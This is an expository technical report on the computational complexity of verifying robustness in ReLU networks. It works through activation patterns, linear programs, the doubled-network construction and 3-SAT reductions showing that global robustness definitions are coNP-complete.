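# The computational complexity of global and local robustness in ReLU networks

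## Local and global robustness, and how problems are ranked by difficulty

A neural network is robust if small changes to its input cannot change its output much. Trained networks often lack this property. For example, an image classifier can assign a completely different label to an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Local robustness concerns one given input and its neighbours, while global robustness concerns all inputs. For ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, both properties can be defined mathematically, and a computer can in principle determine with certainty whether either one holds. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, ranks problems like these by the resources needed to solve them, such as time.

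### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

A ReLU network consists of units arranged in layers. Each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias to get a number z. It outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) breaks ties in favour of the class with the smallest index, so every input has exactly one class.

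Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

f = h₁ + h₂

At the input (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and f is 1. The unit h₁ is on, because its weighted sum is positive, and h₂ is off. The activation pattern of an input is the record of which units are on and which are off. Two units allow four patterns, and under each one f reduces to a formula with no max.

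| Pattern | Inputs that have it | f |
|---|---|---|
| both on | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0 | 2x₁ |
| only h₁ on | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ |
| only h₂ on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ > 0 | x₁ − x₂ |
| both off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |

Each pattern occupies a wedge of the plane, and the formulas give the same values where the wedges meet. The graph of f is therefore a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Such a function is continuous and piecewise linear, where "linear" allows for an added constant.

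Deeper networks behave the same way, as we can show layer by layer. In the first hidden layer, every weighted sum z is a linear function of the input. Once we know which of these units are on, each outputs either its z or 0, both of which are linear in the input, so the sums in the second layer are linear in the input too. The same argument applies to each later layer, and *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) states this step in general form. The state of each unit also puts one linear inequality on the input, z > 0 or z ≤ 0. The inputs that share a pattern therefore fill a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides and no dents, which *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) describes with one inequality per hidden unit. Sometimes the inequalities contradict one another, and then no input has that pattern.

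This structure lets us use linear programming. A linear program is the task of finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, often the point that maximizes some linear quantity. Algorithms can solve every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's length. Suppose we fix a pattern and want to know whether any input with that pattern breaks some linear limit on the output. For each unit that is on, we require z ≥ 0 and set its output to z. For each unit that is off, we require z ≤ 0 and set its output to 0. Adding the restrictions on the input and the condition that the output exceeds its limit gives a linear program. That last condition is a strict inequality, but the problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

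When both inputs to the small network are between 0 and 1, f can exceed 1.5. One pattern is enough to show this: with both units on, the conditions are 2x₁ > 1.5 and x₁ > x₂, and the input (0.8, 0.1) meets both. Showing that f cannot exceed 2 requires ruling out every pattern. Neither 2x₁ nor x₁ + x₂ can exceed 2 on this square, and the other two patterns cover only the origin within it, where f is 0.

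A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, each with its own linear program. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units, and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns. The difficulty lies in knowing which linear programs to solve, since any one of them is easy.

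Practical tools often avoid the enumeration by approximating, whereas the complexity results concern exact answers. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues demonstrate a standard approximation that bounds f between 0 and 3 on the same small network and square, although the true range of f is 0 to 2. Such a bound takes little computation and always contains the true range, but it can be too loose to prove a property that holds.

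### Local robustness

Here f(x) denotes the scores that the network gives to an input x, class(x) is the class with the highest score, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs. The usual distance in this field is L∞, the largest change in any single coordinate, which for an image is the largest change to any pixel. Under this distance, the inputs within ε of a given input x₀ form a box, which linear inequalities describe exactly, so the linear programs above remain linear. The L₁ distance, which is the sum of the changes over all coordinates, also works. Euclidean distance gives a round ball, so the argument does not carry over directly.

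A classifier is locally robust at x₀, with radius ε, if

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(x) = class(x₀)

where ∀ means "for all" and ⟹ means "implies". Only x varies here; x₀ and ε are part of the question. For a network whose output is a quantity rather than a class, the conclusion becomes ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ, where δ is the largest output change that the user will tolerate.

Katz and colleagues saw two drawbacks to local robustness. A guarantee at one input does not carry over to unchecked inputs, and someone has to choose a sensible ε for each input separately, since a point far from the boundary between classes should withstand larger changes than a point near it. In *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) add the practical objection that the space of possible images has too many dimensions for any manageable set of neighbourhoods to cover.

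### Four global definitions

The natural remedy is to let x₀ vary as well. Every global definition below therefore concerns pairs of inputs, x and x′, and the definitions differ in which pairs count as violations.

*Output stability* puts a limit on how far the scores can move:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ

Katz and colleagues used a definition of this form, restricted to a chosen region of inputs. (They wrote δ for the input distance and ε for the output tolerance, the reverse of the convention here.) In the small network above, moving each coordinate by at most 0.1 changes f by at most 0.2, whichever flat piece the input is on. The network is therefore output-stable for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, and for no smaller δ. The definition works well near borders between classes, because it allows inputs on either side of a border to have different classes as long as their scores are close.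 Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that the definition measures changes in scores, while users of a classifier want to know whether the label can change. A tiny change in the scores can change the label, and a large one may not.

A *bound on the Lipschitz constant* limits the steepness of the network:

∀x, x′: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a ReLU network with a single output, this constant is the slope of the steepest flat piece. Under the L∞ distance, the steepness of a piece is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The pieces of the example have coefficients (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), so the constant is 2.

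A Lipschitz bound L gives output stability for every ε, with δ = Lε. Output stability for a single pair of ε and δ does not imply the Lipschitz bound L = δ/ε. For example, a function that rises by 0.1 over an interval of length 0.001 and is flat everywhere else is output-stable for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, but its slope reaches 100. Wurm (2024) observes in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that the Lipschitz condition is equivalent to the same condition restricted to pairs of inputs within some ε of each other. This is because the straight line between any two inputs can be divided into short steps and the changes over those steps added up.

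*Plain classification robustness* is the most literal extension of the local definition:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(x) = class(x′)

Nearly every classifier that uses more than one class violates it, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

*Confidence-threshold robustness* is a repair. It exempts inputs about which the network is unsure, on the reasoning that confidence ought to be low near a border. In the asymmetric version, only one input of the pair has to be confident:

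∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) ≥ κ ⟹ class(x) = class(x′)

The user chooses the threshold κ. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write it as δ, but that would clash with the output tolerance, so this report uses κ, as in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024). A higher κ makes the condition easier to satisfy because it covers fewer inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest threshold that works, the minimal globally robust bound κ*. They also state the definition for one class at a time and for changes other than small pixel noise, such as rotating an image or covering part of it.

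"Confidence" has two meanings in this literature. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the margin between the highest score and the next highest, so κ = 0 gives plain classification robustness. Athavale and colleagues, in both papers, use the largest softmax value, where softmax is a formula that turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes, the two measures differ only by a change of scale. With three, they can rank outputs differently. For example, the scores 2, 1 and 1 have a larger margin than 2, 1.1 and −10, but a lower softmax confidence (58% against 71%). The margin is also easier to work with because it is piecewise linear and fits into the linear programs described above. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so the 2024 paper approximates it.

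The symmetric version dates from 2026. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues found the asymmetric condition too strict in practice and proposed that a pair should count as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) ≥ κ and conf(x′) ≥ κ ⟹ class(x) = class(x′)

In one example, a network labels a photograph of a dog "dog" with 95% confidence. After a few pixels are changed, it labels the photograph "cat" with 60% confidence. If the threshold is 80%, this violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. An operator who discards every answer below 80% would not act on the "cat" label. Whether the weaker, symmetric condition is good enough depends on having such an operator, or some other fallback, for answers below the threshold.

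Any network that satisfies the asymmetric condition also satisfies the symmetric one with the same ε and κ. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues show that the reverse can fail, using a network with a single input x and the two scores x and 0. Its softmax confidence is at least 75% when x is at least ln 3 (about 1.10) from zero in either direction. Two confident inputs with different classes are therefore at least 2 ln 3 (about 2.2) apart, so the symmetric condition holds with ε = 1.5. The asymmetric condition fails because the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are only 1.5 apart and have different classes, and the network's confidence at 1.1 is above 75%.

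In all these definitions, "every input" includes meaningless ones, such as images of random noise that no camera would produce. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because the meaningful images generally have no formal description, and a guarantee over all inputs covers the meaningful ones too. However, a network can fail the test because of inputs that nobody cares about.

### What it means for the question to be hard

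ReLU networks of this kind have a fixed, finite number of units and no connections back to earlier layers, so a single pass from input to output completes the computation. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) equivalently defines them as finite directed acyclic graphs. A computer can therefore settle questions about the robustness of any one network in finite time by working through its activation patterns. Once the answer to such a question is recorded, answering it again for that network requires no further computation.

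Complexity theory avoids this by defining a single problem that covers all networks. The input includes the network, ε and anything else the question involves, and the theory describes how the running time of the best algorithm grows as the networks get larger. Size has to include the weights, since a fraction with a thousand digits takes longer to process than ½. Wurm's 2024 paper defines size as the number of units times the length in bits of the longest weight or bias, plus the length of the constraints. This definition requires the weights to be rational numbers, which can be written out in full.

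A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm answers every instance in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a linear program has a solution is in P.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding such a proof may take far longer. For coNP, the same is true of the "no" answers. Local robustness belongs to coNP, and variants of the argument for this recur for almost every definition above. If a network is not robust at x₀, there is a nearby input x with a different class. Wurm's proof of this consists of the activation pattern of x and the inequality that x violates. It doesn't use x itself because x has real coordinates, which, without further argument, are not guaranteed to have a short description. For a ReLU network, the pattern takes one bit per unit, and the proof can be checked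 by solving a single linear program. If the network is robust, the claim covers every input in the box, and nobody knows a kind of proof for it that is always short.

Swapping "yes" and "no" turns a coNP problem into an NP problem, which is why papers can seem to disagree about how hard verification is. Katz and colleagues describe the verification of ReLU networks as NP-complete, while Wurm describes it as coNP-complete. In the NP version, the question is whether a violation exists, and in the coNP version it is whether there is none. A program that answers one question also answers the other.

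To show that a problem is hard, theorists compare it with a problem whose difficulty they already know. The usual choice here is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula such as

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)

in which each variable is true or false, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause with three entries. The problem is whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. Setting a to true and the other two to false works for this formula. Setting a and b to true and c to false does not, because the last clause fails. Some formulas have no solution. If we write down all eight clauses that one can form by negating or not negating each of a, b and c, every assignment makes exactly one of them false. With three variables there are only eight assignments to try, but with 300 there are 2³⁰⁰, as many as the on–off combinations of 300 ReLU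 units.

A reduction quickly translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If 3-SAT reduces to a question about networks, then a fast algorithm for the network question would also solve 3-SAT quickly, so the network question is at least as hard. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined in the same way for coNP, and the standard coNP-complete problem is deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has no solution.

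ReLU units are well suited to such translations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) has the value 1 − max(0, c − a − b), which is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 for the other seven assignments. Adding one such term per clause gives a network that counts the true clauses. But the network's inputs are real numbers, and when every input is ½, every clause term is 1 whatever the formula, so the network can reach the full count for formulas that have no solution. Wurm's 2026 paper contains a network that avoids this problem. Its extra units give both a and ¬a the value 0 when the input for a is ½, and no fractional input scores higher than the string of zeros and ones it rounds to.

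Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no algorithm decides an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in polynomial time on every instance. This concerns the worst case and leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify. To test whether hardness depends on finely tuned weights, Soltanalian added random noise to every weight and bias. He proved, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, that no exact verification algorithm is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. He does not claim that networks trained on real data are usually hard to verify.

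### Questions that alternate

Some questions appear to be harder than anything in NP or coNP. Suppose an attacker may have planted a backdoor in an image classifier, a small patch of pixels that forces the answer j no matter what the rest of the picture shows. To ask whether such a patch exists is to ask whether

∃ patch ∀x: class(x with the patch) = j

where ∃ means "there exists". A candidate patch is short, but it is not a proof that anyone can check quickly, because the check is itself a "for all" question of the same kind as local robustness. Questions with this "exists–for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. The "for all–exists" questions make up Π₂ᵖ; an example is whether every input lies within ε of some input with a different class. Together these classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes with NP and coNP on its first level. Theorists believe that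 each level is strictly harder than the one below.

A question moves up a level of difficulty when it adds a switch between "for all" and "there exists", but not when it only adds variables of the same kind. Wurm derives this for ReLU networks from Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem about statements built from real numbers, addition and comparison. A network fits into such a statement because its weights and the on–off rules of its units are constants. The form of the question gives only an upper bound on its difficulty. Showing that a problem is as hard as its level suggests takes a separate reduction, which Wurm leaves open for the backdoor question with patches of arbitrary real values.

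FP^NP is a useful class for ranking problems whose answer is a number, such as κ*, rather than yes or no. It contains the functions that a computer can compute in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems.

A global robustness claim has the form "for all x, for all x′", which is a single "for all" over pairs, with no switch to "there exists". One bad pair refutes it, just as one bad input refutes a local claim, and two copies of the network side by side can process the pair as a single input. The global question can still seem much harder, perhaps by a whole level, because it contains a local claim for each of infinitely many inputs, and checking a sample of inputs leaves all the others unchecked.

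## How two copies of the network turn a global question into a local one

A single check can settle global robustness, even though there are infinitely many inputs. It is the same kind of check that settles local robustness, but run on a network made of two copies of the original. Since this larger network is easy to build, global robustness is in coNP under most of the definitions above, just as local robustness is.

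### Violations that take two runs

A single run of the network can refute local robustness at x₀. As Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, x₀ is given, so we know its class in advance, and any nearby input with another class is a violation on its own. Global robustness has no such reference point, so a single image labeled "dog" cannot violate it. A violation is a pair of nearby images with different labels, and checking a given pair takes two runs.

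In software verification, a safety property is a requirement that a single run can violate, while a 2-safety property is one that a pair of runs can violate even if neither run is wrong by itself. Athavale and colleagues (2024) classified global robustness as a 2-safety property. Computer security has many such properties. For example, we can't tell from a single output whether a program leaks a password, so we run the program twice, changing only the password, and compare the results. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls these requirements "relational" because they relate several runs to one another.

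### The doubled network

The standard method for 2-safety properties is self-composition, which runs two copies of a system side by side and treats them as one. For a neural network, this means duplicating every unit and connection. If the original has n inputs, k hidden units and m outputs, the doubled network has 2n, 2k and 2m, with no connections between the two copies. Given the input (x, x′), the doubled network computes (f(x), f(x′)) in a single run.

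We only care about pairs of inputs that are close together. For each coordinate i, we therefore require

xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε and x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε

which together mean |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε. Output stability puts a similar limit on each output j:

fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′) ≤ δ and fⱼ(x′) − fⱼ(x) ≤ δ

Global output stability now means that, in a single network, every input satisfying the 2n inequalities on the first line produces an output satisfying the 2m inequalities on the second. Katz and colleagues set the problem up this way for their solver in 2017, negating the output condition so that the solver would search for a violating pair.

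Comparing classes takes slightly more work, because "the two classes differ" is not a linear condition. Athavale and colleagues (2024) run one query per class. For each class a, the solver looks for a pair in which the network assigns x to class a with enough confidence and x′ to a different class. A network with ten classes needs ten queries, and it is robust if none of them finds such a pair.

A network with one input and one hidden unit is enough to show how the local and global questions differ. Let

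f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

for inputs between 0 and 1, and let ε = 0.1. The unit is off up to x = 0.5 and on beyond that. Local robustness at x = 0.3 concerns the inputs from 0.2 to 0.4. The unit is off for all of them, so only one activation pattern is reachable and the output does not change at all. In the doubled network, each copy's unit can be on or off. This gives four pairs of patterns, and all four occur among inputs that are at most 0.1 apart.

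| Unit in the copy on x | Unit in the copy on x′ | f(x) − f(x′) | Largest change | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | everywhere |
| on | off | 2x − 1 | 0.2 | x = 0.6, x′ = 0.5 |
| off | on | 1 − 2x′ | 0.2 | x = 0.5, x′ = 0.6 |
| on | on | 2(x − x′) | 0.2 | for example x = 0.8, x′ = 0.7 |

The largest change is 0.2, so 0.2 is the smallest δ for which f is output-stable. The two mixed rows do not raise the maximum here, but in other networks they can. If two adjacent rising pieces are both shorter than ε, the largest change spans both, and checking the linear pieces one at a time would miss it.

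### A local question on a box

The doubled network does not yet give a local query. A local query under the L∞ distance concerns a box around one point, whereas the inequalities |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε define a diagonal band in the space of pairs. This difference can matter in practice because some verifiers accept only boxes as input regions, and Boetius and Leue designed their method for such verifiers.

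We can get a box by describing each pair as an input x and a shift. Suppose that every coordinate of the original input lies between 0 and 1. The new network takes an input (x, y), where y also has n coordinates between 0 and 1, and computes

tᵢ = xᵢ + ε(2yᵢ − 1)

x′ᵢ = max(0, tᵢ) − max(0, tᵢ − 1)

As yᵢ goes from 0 to 1, the shift goes from −ε to ε. The second line clamps tᵢ to the domain, giving 0 when tᵢ is negative, 1 when tᵢ is above 1, and tᵢ otherwise. One copy of the original network then runs on x and the other on x′.

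This produces exactly the pairs of inputs in the domain that are within ε of each other. Each tᵢ is within ε of xᵢ, and clamping never moves it further away because xᵢ is already in the domain, so x and x′ are always within ε of each other. Conversely, every such pair can be produced by setting yᵢ = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ + ε)/(2ε). This value is between 0 and 1 and makes tᵢ equal to x′ᵢ, which clamping leaves unchanged.

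Leaving out the clamp can produce false alarms. For example, max(0, 10x − 10) is 0 on the whole domain, so it is perfectly stable. But with ε = 0.1, an unclamped shift could move the input from 1 to 1.1, where the value is 1.

The last step is to output the difference D(x, y) = f(x) − f(x′). At the centre of the enlarged box, every coordinate of x and y is ½. The shift there is 0, so x′ equals x and D is 0. The points within distance ½ of the centre make up the entire box. The condition for D to be locally robust at the centre, with radius ½ and tolerance δ, is therefore

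for all x and y in the box: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ

and this is the global output stability of f, with the same δ.

A small change to the output layer turns this into a local question about classes. The new network outputs 2m + 1 scores: the constant δ, followed by Dⱼ and −Dⱼ for each output j. If ties go to the smallest index, the network predicts class 1 whenever no difference exceeds δ. It therefore predicts class 1 at the centre, where every difference is 0. The classifier is then locally robust at the centre, with radius ½, if and only if f is globally output-stable. Wurm's 2024 paper uses nearly the same output layer to turn output robustness at one input into classification robustness at that input.

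For the one-unit example, the whole construction has two inputs and five hidden units:

r = max(0, x), p = max(0, x + 0.2y − 0.1), q = max(0, x + 0.2y − 1.1)

a = max(0, 2r − 1), b = max(0, 2(p − q) − 1)

D = a − b

The units a and b are the two copies of the original unit. The units p and q clamp the shifted input, and r carries x forward one layer so that both copies start at the same depth. At the input (0.6, 0), the shifted input p − q is 0.5, so a is 0.2, b is 0 and D is 0.2, as in the table. At (1, 1), the shift would give 1.1, which the clamp reduces to 1, and D is 0.

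In general, the new network has 2n inputs, 2k + 3n hidden units and one more hidden layer than the original. The 3n term comes from adding three units per coordinate, two for clamping and one for carrying x forward. With many inputs, these extra units can outnumber the copied ones. A classifier for 28-by-28-pixel images with 1,000 hidden units would become a network with 1,568 inputs and 4,352 hidden units, of which 2,352 belong to the gadget. A verifier that accepts linear constraints between inputs can omit the gadget and use only the 2,000 copied units. Either way, the size grows linearly, and a program can construct the new network in polynomial time.

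The resulting query is local only in form, because its neighbourhood covers the entire domain. It therefore does not confine any unit to one state the way the small neighbourhood of 0.3 did. The upper bound still holds, since the local robustness problem allows any radius, but the size of the neighbourhood matters in practice because real verifiers benefit from small ones.

Wurm's 2024 paper contains a version of the gadget for networks whose inputs range over all real numbers. No domain needs protecting in that case, so he applies the clamp to y instead, which can also be any real number. His formula for the shift is

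ε · (max(0, y) − max(0, y − 1) − ½)

and he gives its range as −ε to ε. But the bracket only runs from −½ to ½, so the range is really −ε/2 to ε/2, and the formula needs an extra factor of 2. Without it, the construction would test only pairs that are at most ε/2 apart. For max(0, 2x − 1) with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15, it would find no change larger than 0.1 and declare the network stable, although moving from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the output by 0.2. Multiplying the formula by 2 repairs the proof.

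Wurm reduces global output stability to a different problem, network equivalence, which is deciding whether two networks compute the same function. For each output j, his network computes max(0, fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′) − δ) and the same expression with x and x′ exchanged. These outputs are 0 everywhere exactly when the original network is output-stable, so deciding stability means checking whether his network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0.

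### Why the global question is in coNP

Global output stability is in coNP because it translates into a local robustness query, and local robustness is in coNP. Membership can also be proved directly, and that proof extends to the other definitions.

If a network is not output-stable, some pair of inputs within ε of each other has outputs that differ by more than δ in some coordinate j. Let x be the input with the larger value of fⱼ and x′ the other. The short proof of the violation consists of the activation patterns of x and x′ and the number j. For a network with 300 hidden units, the patterns take 600 bits, twice as many as in the local case.

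To check the proof, a computer writes down a linear program. Its variables are the coordinates of x and x′ and the value of every hidden unit in both copies. The conditions are as follows:

1. Both inputs lie in the domain, and |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for each i.
2. Every unit in both copies meets the linear conditions for the state, on or off, that its pattern lists.
3. The outputs satisfy fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′) > δ.

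Any solution is a violation, because condition 2 forces the variables to take the values that the two copies compute. Conversely, any violation satisfies all three conditions for its own patterns. To handle the strict inequality in condition 3, the computer can maximize fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′) under the other conditions and compare the maximum with δ.

In the one-unit example with δ = 0.15, the patterns "on for x, off for x′" are a valid proof of instability. The linear program's constraints are x ≥ 0.5, x′ ≤ 0.5, x − x′ ≤ 0.1 and 2x − 1 > 0.15, and the pair (0.6, 0.5) satisfies them. The patterns "off, off" fail the check because they give the condition 0 > 0.15. With δ = 0.2, the network is stable, but this method shows it only by checking that all four pairs of patterns fail.

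The other definitions need only a different third condition. Here s_c(x) is the score of class c at the input x.

| Definition | What the proof adds to the two patterns | Condition on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound L | an output j | fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′) exceeds both L(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) and L(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) for every i |
| Plain classification robustness | two different classes a and b | a has the highest score at x, and b at x′ |
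| Confidence threshold, asymmetric | a and b | the same, and s_a(x) − s_c(x) ≥ κ for every other class c |
| Confidence threshold, symmetric | a and b | the same, and also s_b(x′) − s_c(x′) ≥ κ for every other class c |

The Lipschitz bound has no ε, so its linear program leaves out the limit on the distance between x and x′. The last two rows measure confidence by the margin between the scores. Softmax confidence is not piecewise linear, so the proof does not cover it.

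Wurm (2026) derives the same upper bound from the logical form of the question. We can write each unit's on–off rule as a short formula and combine these formulas into one statement about x, x′ and the values of all the units in both copies. The unit values are new variables, but they don't need a "there exists" because x and x′ completely determine them. We can therefore put them under the same "for all" as the inputs: for all inputs and all unit values, if the values are the ones that the network computes and the inputs are close, then the outputs are close. This statement has only one kind of quantifier, so Sontag's theorem places it in coNP. Wurm describes the proofs that guess a pattern and solve a linear program as the one-quantifier case of that theorem.

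All of these arguments give only an upper bound on the difficulty of the global question.

### The size of a counterexample

The proof is a pair of patterns rather than a pair of violating inputs because, as in the local case, the inputs might not have a short description. Anyone could check a violating pair by running the network twice, but if every such pair for some network needed exponentially many digits, just reading the proof would take exponential time.

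Katz and his colleagues overlooked the problem in the 2017 paper that introduced their solver, Reluplex. They argued that verification is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this proof is incomplete because it puts no limit on the length of the guessed input. They also noted that a later, extended version of the Reluplex paper left the gap open, though they had no doubt that the result was true.

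They repaired it by changing what one guesses. Their problem, reachability, is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear conditions leads to an output that satisfies others. They write the network as a linear program with one extra constraint per unit, which sets a variable equal to a piecewise linear function of the others. For each of these constraints, they guess which linear piece applies, which for a ReLU unit means guessing whether it is on or off. This leaves an ordinary linear program. The method works for any piecewise linear activation function.

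The repair also makes the original idea work. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. This is because an optimum can usually be found at a corner of the feasible region, where enough of the inequalities hold with equality to determine every variable. Solving those equations gives fractions of limited length. In the one-unit example, the equations x − x′ = 0.1 and x′ = 0.5 give the corner (0.6, 0.5). Sälzer and Lange conclude that whenever a suitable input exists, there is one of polynomial length. For the doubled network, this means that every unstable network has a violating pair of polynomial length, which can be checked by running the network twice. The proof that such a pair exists still relies on the activation patterns.

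Sälzer and Lange also consider a translation into mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets one variable that is 0 when the unit is on and 1 when it is off. The translation requires upper and lower limits on every unit's weighted sum, and in general such limits are only certain to exist if the inputs are bounded. It therefore suits images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Wurm's definition of global robustness lets the inputs range over all real numbers, so the translation doesn't suit it, but guessing the patterns still works.

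Sälzer and Lange observe that if the number of ReLU units is at most a fixed constant, reachability can be decided in polynomial time by trying every activation pattern. The same holds for global robustness, because two copies of the network have only twice as many units, which is still at most a constant.

### A general form for properties of several runs

Boetius and Leue extended the construction to other global properties. They surround the copies of the network with two small, hand-built networks. The first, the generator, maps each point in a box to a group of inputs that need comparing. A separate copy of the original network runs on each of these inputs. The second, the checker, takes the inputs and the copies' outputs and computes one number, which is at least 0 exactly when the group satisfies the property. Together these parts form a single network, and the global property holds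 if and only if that network's output is never negative on the box.

For output stability, the generator takes x and a shift τ whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. It produces x and the clamped version of x + τ. The checker computes

δ − maxⱼ |fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)|

(Boetius and Leue swap the letters ε and δ, and their description of the clamp also swaps "minimum" and "maximum". The correct operation takes the maximum with the lower end of the range and the minimum with the upper end.) ReLU units can compute all of these steps exactly, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b) and |a| = max(a, −a).

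The checker receives the inputs as well as the outputs because some properties compare the two. For a Lipschitz bound, it computes L · ‖x − x′‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖. It can also combine conditions by taking a maximum for "or" and a minimum for "and". Boetius and Leue use such a combination for a definition of global robustness in which the classifier has an extra class for inputs where it is not robust. A pair passes if x or x′ falls into the extra class, or both fall into the same ordinary class.

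Some properties need more than two copies. Suppose a hiring model takes an applicant's data, including a sensitive attribute with five possible values. A simple fairness requirement is that changing this attribute alone never changes the decision. The generator takes one applicant and produces five versions, one for each value, and five copies of the model process them. This requirement illustrates the method, but Boetius and Leue regard it as too simple for real use because a model can satisfy it just by not receiving the attribute. The question is still whether all points in a box satisfy a condition, so it remains in coNP. A proof of a violation now contains five activation patterns instead of two.

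The two copies can share some of their inputs. Wurm's 2026 paper studies non-interference, the requirement that a network's output not depend on the secret part of its input. Wurm gives both copies the same public inputs but separate secret inputs. The network satisfies the requirement exactly when the two copies always produce the same output, so a tool that decides network equivalence can also decide non-interference. To use such a tool, the user only needs a program that duplicates the network and connects the inputs correctly.

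Until recently, this duplication was awkward to express in VNN-LIB, the common file format for verification queries, which is used in the field's annual competition. Its first version allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies into a single model file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists two drawbacks of this workaround: solvers could not apply what they had deduced about one copy to the other, and the file being verified was no longer the file in use. Version 2.0 lets a query declare a second network as "equal-to" the first, and the paper names global robustness as one of the uses. Both declarations must refer to the same model file, so a solver can rely on the two copies having identical weights.

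## Which definitions are coNP-complete

Every global definition introduced above is coNP-complete when we use the L∞ distance between inputs and measure confidence by the margin between scores. In complexity terms, they are therefore exactly as hard as local robustness. The doubled network gave the upper bound. The lower bound needs a reduction from 3-SAT or a similar problem for each definition, and one small network is enough for most of them.

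### A network that counts true clauses

The clause-counting network in Wurm's 2026 paper, here called M, has n real inputs for a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. For each variable a with input z, the first hidden layer computes a value for a and a value for ¬a:

v(a) = 2·max(0, z − ½) − 2·max(0, z − 1)

v(¬a) = 2·max(0, ½ − z) − 2·max(0, −z)

v(a) rises from 0 to 1 as z rises from ½ to 1, and v(¬a) rises from 0 to 1 as z falls from ½ to 0. Each value is constant outside its own range, so at least one of them is always 0, and both are 0 at z = ½.

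The second hidden layer adds up the values of the three entries in each clause and caps the sum s at 1, using max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1). The output M is the sum of the m clause values. The whole network has 4n + 2m hidden units. For the formula

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)

it gives the following values.

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Third clause | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
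| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.75, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
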